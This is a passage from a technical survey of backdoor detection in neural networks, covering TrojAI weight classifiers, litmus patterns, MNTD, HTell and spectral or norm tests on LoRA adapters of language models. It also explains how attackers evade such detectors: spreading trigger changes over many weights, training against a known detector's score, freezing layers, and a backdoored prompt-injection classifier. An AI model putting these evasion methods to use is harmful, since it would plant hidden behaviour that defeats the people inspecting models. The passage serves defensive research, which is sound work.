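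Logistic regression turns the selected weights x into a probability of poisoning,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and chooses w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy over the N training models,

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one. (The paper labels clean models −1, but this formula needs 0.) A penalty on large values of w limits overfitting. For the TrojAI rounds, Huster and colleagues set its strength by repeatedly holding out 10% of the training models and checking the predictions on them.

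They ran the same method in six rounds of TrojAI, whereas their competitors usually tailored a detector to each one.

| Round | Task | Training models | Linear classifier, AUC | Best other entry, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
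| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Apart from round 13, these are very good results for a method that uses no knowledge of images, text or triggers. Without the subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. The subtraction made no difference in the two reinforcement-learning rounds, as expected, since those models started from random weights and had no common ancestor. The image and language models started from standard pretrained ones. TrojAI's preference for training from scratch was therefore mostly not followed in practice, which probably made the task easier for the linear classifier.

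### How many labelled models it takes

Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needs about 50 training models, although some architectures need only a few. Part of the reason is that, with so many weights to choose from, a classifier trained on few models can pick weights that separate clean from poisoned models only by chance. Suppose an architecture has 100 million weights and the inspector has 11 clean and 12 poisoned examples. There are 1,352,078 ways to choose 11 models out of 23, so a weight unrelated to backdoors has a 2 in 1,352,078 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, with either group having the higher values. About 150 weights would do so by luck. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is practically zero. Real weights don't vary independently, so the true figures will differ.

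Round 9 had 210 training models, but they covered nine combinations of language task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier. Some of the classifiers worked, but many did poorly. The evaluators later released the round's test models, and when Huster and colleagues added those to the training set, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on the holdout models, with an average of 0.77. The extra data improved the results, but they were still worse than those of the other rounds.

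### Sorting the weights

A classifier that assigns a meaning to each position in the list should perform poorly when every model has its neurons in a different order. Huster and colleagues tested this on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition in which all models started from random weights and the attackers had tried to evade detection. The unsorted method did badly on most of them.

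To fix this, they sorted each tensor's weights from smallest to largest before training the classifier. The matrix W₁ flattens to (1, 2, 3, −1), and the version with swapped neurons flattens to (3, −1, 1, 2), but both sort to (−1, 1, 2, 3), so the order of the neurons no longer affects the result. Sorting keeps every value but discards the information about which neurons each weight connects. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, −1) sorts to the same list, although it computes a different function.

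| Starting weights | Architecture and data | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | Vision transformer, GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Pretrained | MobileNet, round 11 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pretrained | ResNet, round 11 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
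| Pretrained | Vision transformer, round 11 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped a great deal with models trained from scratch but sometimes did harm with fine-tuned ones, whose neurons had stayed in place. On the official round 11 test, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99. In round 15, on fine-tuned language models, the sorted version scored 0.81 and the unsorted one 0.97.

The CIFAR-100 result is odd because the unsorted classifier was perfect even though the neurons were in random order. Poisoning may have shifted the weights of some layer as a whole. If every weight in a layer tends to be slightly larger in poisoned models, the classifier can use the weights at any position in that layer.

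Huster and colleagues also trained 400 models from scratch on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, with two triggers. After sorting, the detector reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models. They then trained the detector on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other. The sorted version scored between 0.83 and 1.00, and the unsorted one between 0.45 and 0.63. So at least in this small experiment, the sorted version had learned something about backdoors that did not depend on the trigger.

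They tried more elaborate remedies too, such as matching up the neurons of different models before comparing them. None reliably beat sorting.

### Networks that take weights as input

Sorting throws information away, and one might hope to do better with a neural network that reads the raw weights and is built so that the order of the neurons cannot affect its answer. SRI International, another TrojAI contractor, worked out how to construct one. Suppose a function takes three numbers whose order means nothing. A general formula with terms up to the second power has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the numbers themselves and nine for their products. If reordering the numbers must never change the result, the three coefficients of the numbers have to be equal, and so do the three of the squares and the six of the cross products. Four free coefficients remain, and the formula becomes

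f(x) = a + b Σxᵢ + c Σxᵢ² + d (Σxᵢ)²

The general formula for N numbers has N² + N + 1 coefficients, while this one still has four. The rows and columns of a weight matrix can both change order, so SRI's networks combine row averages, column averages and certain matrix products, with ordinary learned layers in between.

The results were disappointing. On the PDF-malware models of round 12, a network that read the raw weights scored 0.80 and a similar one that read only histograms of the weights and singular values scored 0.67, while ICSI's statistics and decision trees scored 0.99. In round 11 the histogram version scored 0.68, against 0.99 for the linear classifier. Reese and colleagues suggest that the networks did poorly because they ignored the order of the layers as well as that of the neurons, and because the histograms held too little information. The raw-weight version also needs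 more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory to handle ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, so SRI tried it only in round 12. Replacing the weights with gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on a given input, raised the round 11 score to 0.90, but this requires running the model on inputs with candidate triggers.

Networks of this kind have also become a research field outside backdoor detection. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes trained weights as a new type of data, which public model repositories now supply in large amounts. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) was an important step. It introduced layers that take a whole network's weights as input and are equivariant, meaning that reordering the input network's neurons reorders the layer's output in the same way and changes nothing else. Averaging at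 the end then gives an answer that doesn't depend on the order. These layers take into account the link between neighbouring matrices, whereas SRI analysed each matrix by itself. The first versions handled only simple feedforward and convolutional networks. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) gives an algorithm that builds suitable layers for any collection of weight tensors from a description of the tensors' symmetries.

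*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) lists eight example uses for such networks, including predicting a model's accuracy from its weights and choosing which weights to prune, but not backdoor detection. In TrojAI, the cruder methods of sorting and summary statistics did better than networks designed around permutation symmetry.

### Does spare capacity hide backdoors?

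Reese et al. and Huster et al. both suggest that backdoors are harder to find in models that are larger than their task requires, because a backdoor can use the superfluous weights. In a network that needs all its weights for the task, a backdoor has to alter some of those weights, and the change may be detectable.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives some theoretical support for the first half of this argument. It defines the memorisation capacity of a learning problem as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a classifier can attach arbitrary labels while still getting ordinary inputs right. It proves that, in its framework, this quantity determines whether a backdoor attack is possible. For example, suppose a spam filter computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and rejects an email if the result is positive, where x₁ measures suspicious wording and x₂ counts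 a rare character that ordinary emails never contain. On ordinary emails x₂ is 0, so w₂ can take any value without affecting accuracy. An attacker who gets the filter to learn a large negative w₂ can get spam through by adding the character. If ordinary emails sometimes contained the character, changing w₂ would reduce accuracy and the attack might fail.

Manoj and Blum's theorem covers whether a backdoor can exist, but not whether an inspector could see it in the weights. In the spam filter, it might be obvious as one large weight. An attacker can hide it by spreading the change over many weights. Suppose the trigger has to shift a score by 10. If it raises one unused feature by 1, the weight on that feature has to change by 10. If it raises 1,000 unused features by 1 each, each weight has to change by only 0.01. If those weights still have their random starting values, with a standard deviation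 of, say, 0.03, no single one will stand out. Their average would still rise by 0.01, about ten times its normal variation, but to find the backdoor this way, an inspector would have to know which thousand weights to average.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the argument. ICSI found that detection got worse as models got larger, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues warn that other things changed along with size. A larger model yields more features, and a classifier with more features needs more training models to avoid overfitting. The models also had different architectures, and backdoors may be easier to detect in ResNets than in VGGs. Huster and colleagues noticed in round 9 that, on question answering, their detector did worse on RoBERTa than on the less complex Electra and DistilBERT, but the same doubts apply. In their own results, the sorted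 classifier also detected backdoors perfectly in ResNet-18 models, an apparent counterexample because these models have about 11 million weights, far more than CIFAR-10 requires.

I expect spare capacity to matter, but nobody seems to have measured its effect separately from those of the other factors. Huster and colleagues propose not training models much larger than the task needs, so that tampering is more conspicuous. They call this defence unexplored.

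### The failure in round 13

NIST designed round 13 partly to answer this question. In *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, Majurski (2023) described its models as having more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, the large collection of everyday photographs used in round 10. The linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 in round 10 to 0.52 in round 13, which seems to strongly support the spare-capacity argument.

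Unfortunately, a lot else changed between the two rounds. According to NIST's documentation for the later round, *object-detection-feb2023*, the evaluators also wanted to test detectors on several kinds of image. Some models learned from artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and others from aerial photographs. A trigger could change an object's label, delete the box around it, move the box or add a new one. Some triggers worked only in the right place, colour, texture or shape. The round had three architectures instead of two and fewer training models, so each classifier had about 40 examples to learn from instead of 72. Huster and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the training and test sets in both models and triggers. Their Fashion MNIST experiment suggests that a new trigger alone need not make a classifier fail, but that experiment changed only the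 trigger.

Other detectors did find evidence in round 13. ICSI's weight statistics scored 0.75, so the weights contained some evidence. SRI scored 0.51 with gradients and 0.76 with tables of which objects the model mistook for which, which requires running the model. The only entry above 0.8 used trigger inversion.

Classifiers that do well on their own round often do badly on others. Reese and colleagues ran each detector from three early image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors, built for round 3, did well on that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team improved over time, and some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. All three rounds had the same task, and most detectors could not run on rounds with a different task.

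In a separate analysis of many TrojAI detectors, including ones that don't use weights, the evaluators found that most were robust to changes in architecture and dataset but extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the noise level. This is a problem for scanning public repositories, because uploaders choose their own training settings, and an inspector often can't find out what those were, let alone train a hundred labelled models to match.

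## Litmus patterns and other learned test inputs

Reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its weight matrices but not its outputs. An inspector can therefore avoid dealing with neuron order by feeding the same artificial inputs to every model and training a meta-classifier on the outputs.

### How litmus patterns work

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of clean and poisoned networks on each of several image datasets. They then searched for a few artificial images they could use to distinguish the two groups.

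1. Start with M arbitrary images z₁, …, z_M and an untrained classifier h.
2. Feed the images through each trained network fₙ and record its logits, the scores that it gives the K classes before converting them to probabilities.
3. Pool the logits, here by joining them into one list of K × M numbers.
4. Let h turn the list into a probability that the network is poisoned.
5. Compare this with the true label, and use backpropagation to adjust both h and the pixels of the images. The trained networks stay as they are.
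6. Repeat until the error stops falling.

In symbols, the search minimises

Σₙ L(h(g(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M))), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ)

over the images and the classifier. Here cₙ is 1 for a poisoned network and 0 for a clean one, L penalises wrong predictions, and g is the pooling step. Taking the average or the maximum over the images instead of joining the lists worked no better. R is the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, whereas 0, 1, 0, 1 has 3, so the penalty favours smooth patches over speckle.

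Suppose there are three classes and only one pattern. A clean network might give the logits (0.2, −0.1, 0.1), and a network with a backdoor to class 2 might give (0.1, 2.4, 0.0). If h adds up the logits, subtracts 1 and converts the result to a probability of a backdoor, the clean network gets −0.8, or 31%, and the backdoored one gets 1.5, or 82%. The same h would work for a backdoor to class 1 or class 3.

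Adjusting the pixels can widen this gap. Leaving out the smoothness penalty, the chain rule gives the effect of each pixel on the total error:

∂L/∂zₘ = Σₙ Jₙ(zₘ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂fₙ(zₘ)

Jₙ(zₘ) is the table of derivatives of network n's logits with respect to the pixels. If brightening a pixel raises some logit in most of the poisoned networks but not in the clean ones, the search will brighten that pixel. Kolouri and colleagues also switched off random neurons in the trained networks during the search to make the patterns depend less on the details of one architecture.

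### Results on unseen triggers

Kolouri and colleagues designed 20 triggers for each dataset, 7×7 pixels for TinyImageNet and 5×5 for the others. They used ten in the training models and the other ten in the test models. Each backdoor worked only on images of one source class. For traffic signs and TinyImageNet, the test models also had pairs of source and target classes that did not occur in training.

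The table gives AUCs on the test models. The noise column is the best result from 1, 5 or 10 images of random pixels.

| Dataset and architecture | Clean / poisoned models | Noise | Neural Cleanse variant | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 900 / 900 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 500 / 500 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
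| GTSRB, VGG-like | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-like | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.58 | not run | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-like | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.61 | not run | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The noise test uses the same pooling and the same kind of trained classifier as the litmus patterns, so the difference in their results comes from optimising the pixels. On MNIST, optimising them makes little difference until the backdoors get weaker. When Kolouri and colleagues lowered the ratio of poisoned to clean training images from 50% to 1%, the score with five litmus patterns stayed above 0.95, while the score with noise fell to almost 0.60.

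The comparison with Neural Cleanse is less informative. Neural Cleanse is a trigger-inversion method that searches for the smallest change that makes a model assign other images to a given class. An unusually small change for one class suggests a backdoor. Kolouri and colleagues ran their own variant, which assumes the trigger size is known and tries every pair of source and target classes. The traffic-sign dataset has 1,806 such pairs, and the search took about 30 minutes per model, compared with about 20 milliseconds for litmus patterns. These times exclude training the labelled models.

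Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each litmus pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, so a poisoned network is likely to react to some part of it. Consistent with this, the patterns do worse on triggers unlike those in the training models. On traffic signs, patterns made with 7×7 triggers scored 0.83 on models with 5×5 triggers, and 0.80 the other way round. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, objects that the method tacitly assumes a known trigger size. The traffic-sign scores suggest that assuming the wrong size weakens the method but doesn't make it useless. The patterns also worked on networks of random depth and width and, with some loss, transferred between VGGs and ResNets in both directions.

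### Shadow models with many kinds of backdoor

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, developed a similar method, MNTD, for an inspector who can query a model but can't see its weights. The inspector trains many small stand-in models, called shadow models, on whatever clean data is available. Xu and colleagues used 2% of each standard training set for this and gave the attacker 50%. With so little data, the shadow models classified only 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 61% for the clean models under inspection.

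The inspector doesn't know what backdoor to expect, so Xu and colleagues sample the shadow models' backdoors from a broad family, a procedure they call jumbo learning. An input x with a trigger becomes

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ ((1 − α)t + αx)

This is the earlier patch formula with the pattern renamed t and a transparency α added. If α is 0.8, a pixel with the value 0.5 under a trigger pixel of 1.0 becomes 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. For each shadow model, the procedure randomly draws m, t, α, the target class and the amount of poisoned data, which is between 5% and 50% of the clean data. In the image tasks, the trigger is usually a square from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, but one time in five it is a faint pattern over the whole picture. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) contrasts this variety with the fixed square patterns in the litmus experiments.

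The rest closely resembles the litmus method. Ten queries start as random numbers, and training tunes them together with a two-layer meta-classifier that takes the models' outputs as input. Without tuning, the AUC dropped by as much as 0.30. The tuned queries for MNIST contain small local patterns, which fits the collage idea, since most of the shadow models had small triggers.

Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 poisoned shadow models for each task, and tested MNTD on 256 clean models and 256 poisoned ones per attack. They also tried a one-class variant, which uses only clean shadow models. It minimises

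½‖θ‖² + (1/ν)(1/m) Σᵢ max(0, ρ − sᵢ) − ρ

where sᵢ is the meta-classifier's score for clean model i, θ is its weights, m is now the number of models, and ν sets how heavily to penalise clean models that score below the cut-off ρ. The last term pushes ρ up, so the result is a tight boundary around the clean models, and the inspector suspects any model outside it.

| Task | MNTD, local trigger | MNTD, blended trigger | One-class, local | One-class, blended |
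|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 or less |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Spoken commands | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Electricity use (tabular) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews (text) | 0.89 | not applicable | 0.50 or less | not applicable |

The text result required more access than the others. Backpropagation can't adjust words by small amounts, so Xu and colleagues tuned the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. The inspector has to feed these lists in directly.

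If the one-class variant worked reliably, nobody would have to guess what backdoors look like. Xu and colleagues do not explain its failures. One possible reason is that tuning without poisoned examples favours inputs on which clean models agree, and poisoned models may respond to those inputs in the same way. On MNIST the one-class queries came to look like digits, and a poisoned model is designed to behave normally on ordinary digits. This doesn't explain why the variant did so well on electricity data.

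The full method also detected backdoors outside the family it was trained on. Its AUC was at least 0.98 on all-to-all attacks and at least 0.99 on attacks that retrain a finished model with a computed trigger. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, where the shadow models had five architectures and the inspected models had a sixth, the AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Preparing the MNIST detector took about 14 hours, and each inspection then took 2.6 milliseconds.

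### Backdoors or training time

In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran MNTD with the original code and found two serious problems.

To classify a single model, an inspector needs a score threshold. The original code takes it from the scores of the test models, which a real inspector would not have. When Qiu and colleagues instead used the median score of the training shadow models, accuracy fell to about 50% on test sets that were half clean and half poisoned. For one MNIST meta-classifier, the median was −4.69 on the training models and 15.70 on the test models, so the threshold was far too low and the detector flagged nearly every model. The scores still ranked the models well, so the AUC had not revealed the problem.

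The ranking itself depended on how long the models had trained. In the original experiments, the clean and poisoned test models all trained for four passes through the data. When Qiu and colleagues gave the clean CIFAR-10 models eight passes, the AUC for local triggers fell from 0.96 to 0.50. Training the clean models with smaller batches or more data had a similar effect. They also trained 20 clean and 20 poisoned VGG-11s for 50 passes each, and the AUC was 0.43. With 100 passes for the clean models, it was 0.13, so a clean model usually looked more suspicious than a poisoned one.

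Qiu and colleagues conclude that the meta-classifier gives high scores to well-trained models, and that poisoned models score highly mainly because they learn the trigger so thoroughly. The recipe for the shadow models may also contribute to these high scores, because it adds poisoned copies to the clean data. With the same batch size and number of passes, a poisoned model then gets up to 50% more training steps than a clean one, which a meta-classifier could learn to detect.

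The VGG-11s also differed from the shadow models in architecture, so this result doesn't show that MNTD detects only training time. But the TrojAI evaluators found the same sensitivity to training time in other detectors. The litmus experiments did not vary training time separately, so their patterns could have this weakness too.

### Random probes of the prediction head

HTell, a detector by Yu and colleagues, feeds random vectors into a network's head instead of optimising its inputs. If the earlier layers produce only non-negative features, HTell usually draws each number in the vector uniformly between 0 and 1. If the features can be positive or negative, it uses a normal distribution centred on zero and wide enough to cover their range.

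For most architectures, the statistic is the average probability that the head gives to class i over N random vectors:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ pₙ,ᵢ

HTell flags the model if the largest rᵢ exceeds a threshold, and names class i as the target. A perfectly balanced head with ten classes would give each class 0.10, and Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.179 in one ten-class experiment. For PreactResNet-18 they use √(Σₙ pₙ,ᵢ²) instead, which gives more weight to occasional strong responses. For example, the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, 0, 1, 0 have the same average, but this measure is 1.00 for the first set and 1.41 for the second.

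Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class, so more random vectors fall into it. For a head with a single layer, one can calculate part of the effect. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 averages ½, so the average score of class i is

½ Σₖ wᵢₖ + bᵢ

This is half the row sum that Fields and colleagues test, plus the bias. HTell therefore picks up much of the same evidence without opening the weight file, and it also picks up evidence that the row test misses. It found all 10 ResNet-18s with LOTUS backdoors on CIFAR-10 and all 32 of the VGG-16s with patch triggers, while the row test found only one of each. VGG-16's head has several layers, and running the head combines their effects.

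HTell detects 99% of poisoned models, counting a detection only if HTell also identifies the right target class. An inspection takes an average of about 13 milliseconds on a graphics card. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* reports about 1 millisecond for DFBScanner, which inspects a model without running it.

For all-to-all and clean-label attacks, Yu and colleagues compare the whole list of rᵢ with the average list for clean models, as they did with row averages. This comparison detected 693 of 700 all-to-all models and flagged 8 of 210 clean ones, but it can't identify a target.

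HTell needs labelled models but no images from the task. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 poisoned models to choose the distribution, statistic and threshold for each architecture. Someone with a new architecture would have to repeat this work. The choice of distribution matters because, on PreactResNet-18, HTell detected 57% of the poisoned models with uniform vectors and 98% with normally distributed ones. Yu and colleagues also ranked mixed collections of models without a threshold, and the poisoned models came out near the top, with an average precision above 91% in every mixture.

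Freezing the head, which defeats the row test, also works against HTell. It reduced detection to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on traffic signs. Applying the random vectors at the last block of the feature extractor instead restored detection to 92% and 89%, though an attacker who expected this could presumably freeze that block as well. Yu and colleagues also saw differences between clean and poisoned models in object detection and reinforcement learning, but they report full results only for image classifiers.

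### Closer to a test suite than to static analysis

A set of litmus patterns works like a fixed test suite. The inspector runs every model on the same inputs and checks the outputs. Unlike an ordinary software test, a litmus pattern has no correct output, so the meta-classifier has to learn from the reference population how clean models respond. What it learned can become wrong when people change how they train models.

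*Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) also compares learned inputs with dynamic analysis, which means running a binary program instead of only reading its code. It found that a simple classifier with enough learned inputs predicts networks' accuracy better than a graph-based network that uses only their weights. The two are about equal when the graph network also gets learned inputs. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) lists scores of 0.889 and 0.936 on two benchmarks for the simple method with 128 inputs, against 0.885 and 0.938 for the graph network with the same number. Running a network should help predict its accuracy, because accuracy depends on its behavior on ordinary inputs. These results may not carry over to detecting backdoors, which ordinary inputs don't reveal.

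Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, report that reading the weights did much better in their 2022 contest, which supplied the models Huster and colleagues used to test sorting. The organisers had trained the poisoned models to resemble clean ones and to ignore inexact triggers, which should defeat a collage of approximate triggers. MNTD scored 0.63, while the winning team scored 0.9998, using simple statistics of each layer's weights for most of the datasets. In a separate track, contestants built poisoned models on which MNTD did no better than chance, even when the organisers trained it on those models.

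A fixed test suite has a more basic limitation as well. The verdict depends on the model only through its responses f(z₁), …, f(z_M), so two models that respond identically to those inputs get the same verdict, whatever they do on all others. With ten patterns and ten classes, the meta-classifier sees 100 numbers. An attacker who knows the patterns and the meta-classifier can add the detector's score to the training objective,

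L_train + λ · L_detector

and train the backdoor while keeping the score low. Both Kolouri and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that this defeats their detectors, in the latter case with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. Xu and colleagues' remedy is to give the meta-classifier secret random weights and tune new queries to suit it. Against attackers who practised on a random meta-classifier of their own, this version scored between 0.76 and 0.97. A sound static analyser doesn't need this kind of secrecy, because it covers all executions of the program.

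The verdict is also hard to act on, because a litmus test gives only a probability, without a location in the network or a trigger to try. The null-pointer checker reports a line of code and the contradiction in it, which a programmer can confirm in a minute. HTell gives the user somewhat more to act on by identifying the target class, but the user still has to find the trigger.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested MNTD with its last layer changed to predict either the target class or the position of the trigger, using only poisoned models. It predicted the right class for 28.6% of them. Its predictions of the trigger's position had an average overlap of 5.5% with the true position, measured as the area the two patches share divided by the total area they cover. The team that won both tracks, which used trigger inversion as part of its approach, predicted the right class for 98.6% of the models,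 but its overlap was only 28.4%.

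## Reading the weight changes of fine-tuned language models

By July 2025, people could download more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single language model, Llama 2 7B, from the model repository Hugging Face, according to Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*. Someone who downloads one of these versions can usually get the base model too, and subtract its weights:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

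The weight difference ΔW is easier to read than the full weights. The order of the neurons is rarely a problem, and subtracting the base model's weights removes what it had already learned, which accounts for most of the full weights and is unrelated to the backdoor. The difference contains the effects of fine-tuning, both legitimate and malicious.

### Low-rank adapters

Often the inspector doesn't even need to subtract, because people share the difference itself. They do this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to fine-tune large models with little memory. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, describe how it works. The base matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, stays fixed. Training adjusts only two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns. The layer then computes

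y = W₀x + BAx

so the weight difference is the product BA. If d and k are 4,096 and the rank r is 16, W₀ has 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 131,072. The file that people upload, called an adapter, contains only B and A.

The small rank also restricts the difference, since BA has at most r nonzero singular values. Suppose r is 1, B is the column (2, 1) and A is the row (3, 0, 1). Then BA has the rows (6, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 1). For any input, the adapter adds some multiple of (2, 1) to the output, and A determines the multiple. A simple backdoor could work like this, with A responding to the trigger and B pushing the output towards the attacker's answer.

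Inspectors generally analyse the product BA instead of the two factors. Doubling B and halving A changes every number in the file but not the product. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, point out that infinitely many pairs of factors give the same update, so a classifier trained on the factors may learn the particular pair rather than the update. Finding the singular values of BA takes little compute, and Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, show how to do it without forming the large matrix. They write B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. Multiplying by such matrices doesn't stretch anything, so BA has the same nonzero singular values as R₁R₂ᵀ, which is only 16 by 16 in the example above.

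### Looking for one dominant direction

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of spectral signatures to adapters in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*. They expected a backdoor to concentrate the weight update in one direction, because "if you see the trigger, give this response" is a much simpler rule than most legitimate tasks.

Their first detector examines one layer of the model Llama-3.2-3B. It adds up the updates to the layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which control how the model combines information from different words. It then computes five statistics of the sum:

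- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm
- the concentration, σ₁ / Σσᵢ
- the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high if a few extreme entries dominate

Concentration and entropy measure how evenly the update spreads over its directions. Many analysts calculate them from the squared singular values, often called energy, because the squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the word "energy" but don't square the values, which makes a considerable difference:

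| Singular values | Largest share, squared | Entropy, squared | Largest share, not squared | Entropy, not squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 81/84 = 96% | 0.19 | 9/12 = 75% | 0.84 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9/36 = 25% | 1.39 | 3/12 = 25% | 1.39 |

Neither measure depends on the size of the update. Singular values of 18, 2, 2 and 2 give the same results as the first row, although the norm is twice as large.

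To calibrate the detector, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured the mean μ and standard deviation s of each statistic in 400 clean adapters. For each statistic's value x, they computed z = (x − μ)/s and mapped it to the range from 0 to 1 with ½(1 + tanh(z/2)), so a value two standard deviations above the clean average becomes 0.88. They then used logistic regression to set the weights for combining the five scores. The weight was 0.45 for kurtosis, 0.35 for concentration and only 0.10 for the Frobenius norm.

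The clean adapters came from eight datasets of instructions, questions, mathematics and code. Another 100 adapters were poisoned, half with rare words as triggers and half with particular phrases or contexts, in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. On a test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, the detector passed 49 of the clean ones and caught 48 of the poisoned ones. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, gives the same results: 97% accuracy and less than 2% false positives. (One in 50 is exactly 2%.)

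A later version of the preprint keeps the four attention matrices separate, which gives 20 features instead of five, and adds adapters for Qwen and Gemma models. With a labelled calibration set for each model family, the new detector perfectly separated clean from poisoned test adapters in all three families.

The later version also contains some direct evidence that the dominant direction can carry the backdoor. In some of the poisoned adapters, the trigger makes the model write "HACKED". Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the top singular direction of the output matrix into words and checked whether "HACKED" was among the 20 strongest. It never was in clean adapters. Its average rank was 4.75 with 5% poisoned data but 20.35 with 1%, where 21 means absent, so this method mostly fails to reveal weaker backdoors.

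The benchmark's description lists the datasets behind the clean adapters but only the triggers and poisoning rates for the poisoned ones, so differences in the ordinary training data might contribute to the separation. Separability also varied greatly by layer, from 0.79 at layer 21 to 0.07 at layer 9 on a combined score from 0 to 1, and finding this out involved running poisoned models and comparing their activations. The first version's worked example wrongly gives a concentration of 0.92 for an adapter with a largest singular value of 8.5 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3. Singular values always add up to at least the Frobenius norm, so the concentration can't exceed 8.5/12.3 = 0.69.

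### Norms and the training recipe

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports perfect separation with a much simpler statistic. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack a language model. In the poisoned adapters, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes the model label an attack as harmless. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the backdoor worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed around 95%.

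Each adapter changes 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. For each one, Lelle computed

‖BA‖ / √(number of inputs × number of outputs)

and then took the standard deviation of the 196 results. The four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and the 30 poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119.

The average norm did no better than chance on TrojAI's full image classifiers. It works better on adapters largely because they exclude the base model's weights. Suppose a pretrained matrix has a norm of 100, clean fine-tuning adds a change with a norm of 1.00, and poisoned fine-tuning adds one with a norm of 1.03. If the changes are perpendicular to the original weights, the full matrices have norms of 100.0050 and 100.0053, and almost any other variation between the models would hide the backdoor. An adapter contains only the change, so the norms to compare are 1.00 and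 1.03.

Lelle's adapters also had the same base model, clean data, rank, learning rate and number of training steps, so very little besides the poison could change the norms. When Lelle changed the base model, the result no longer held:

| Base model | Clean / poisoned adapters | AUC, spread of norms | AUC, average norm in MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 / 30 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
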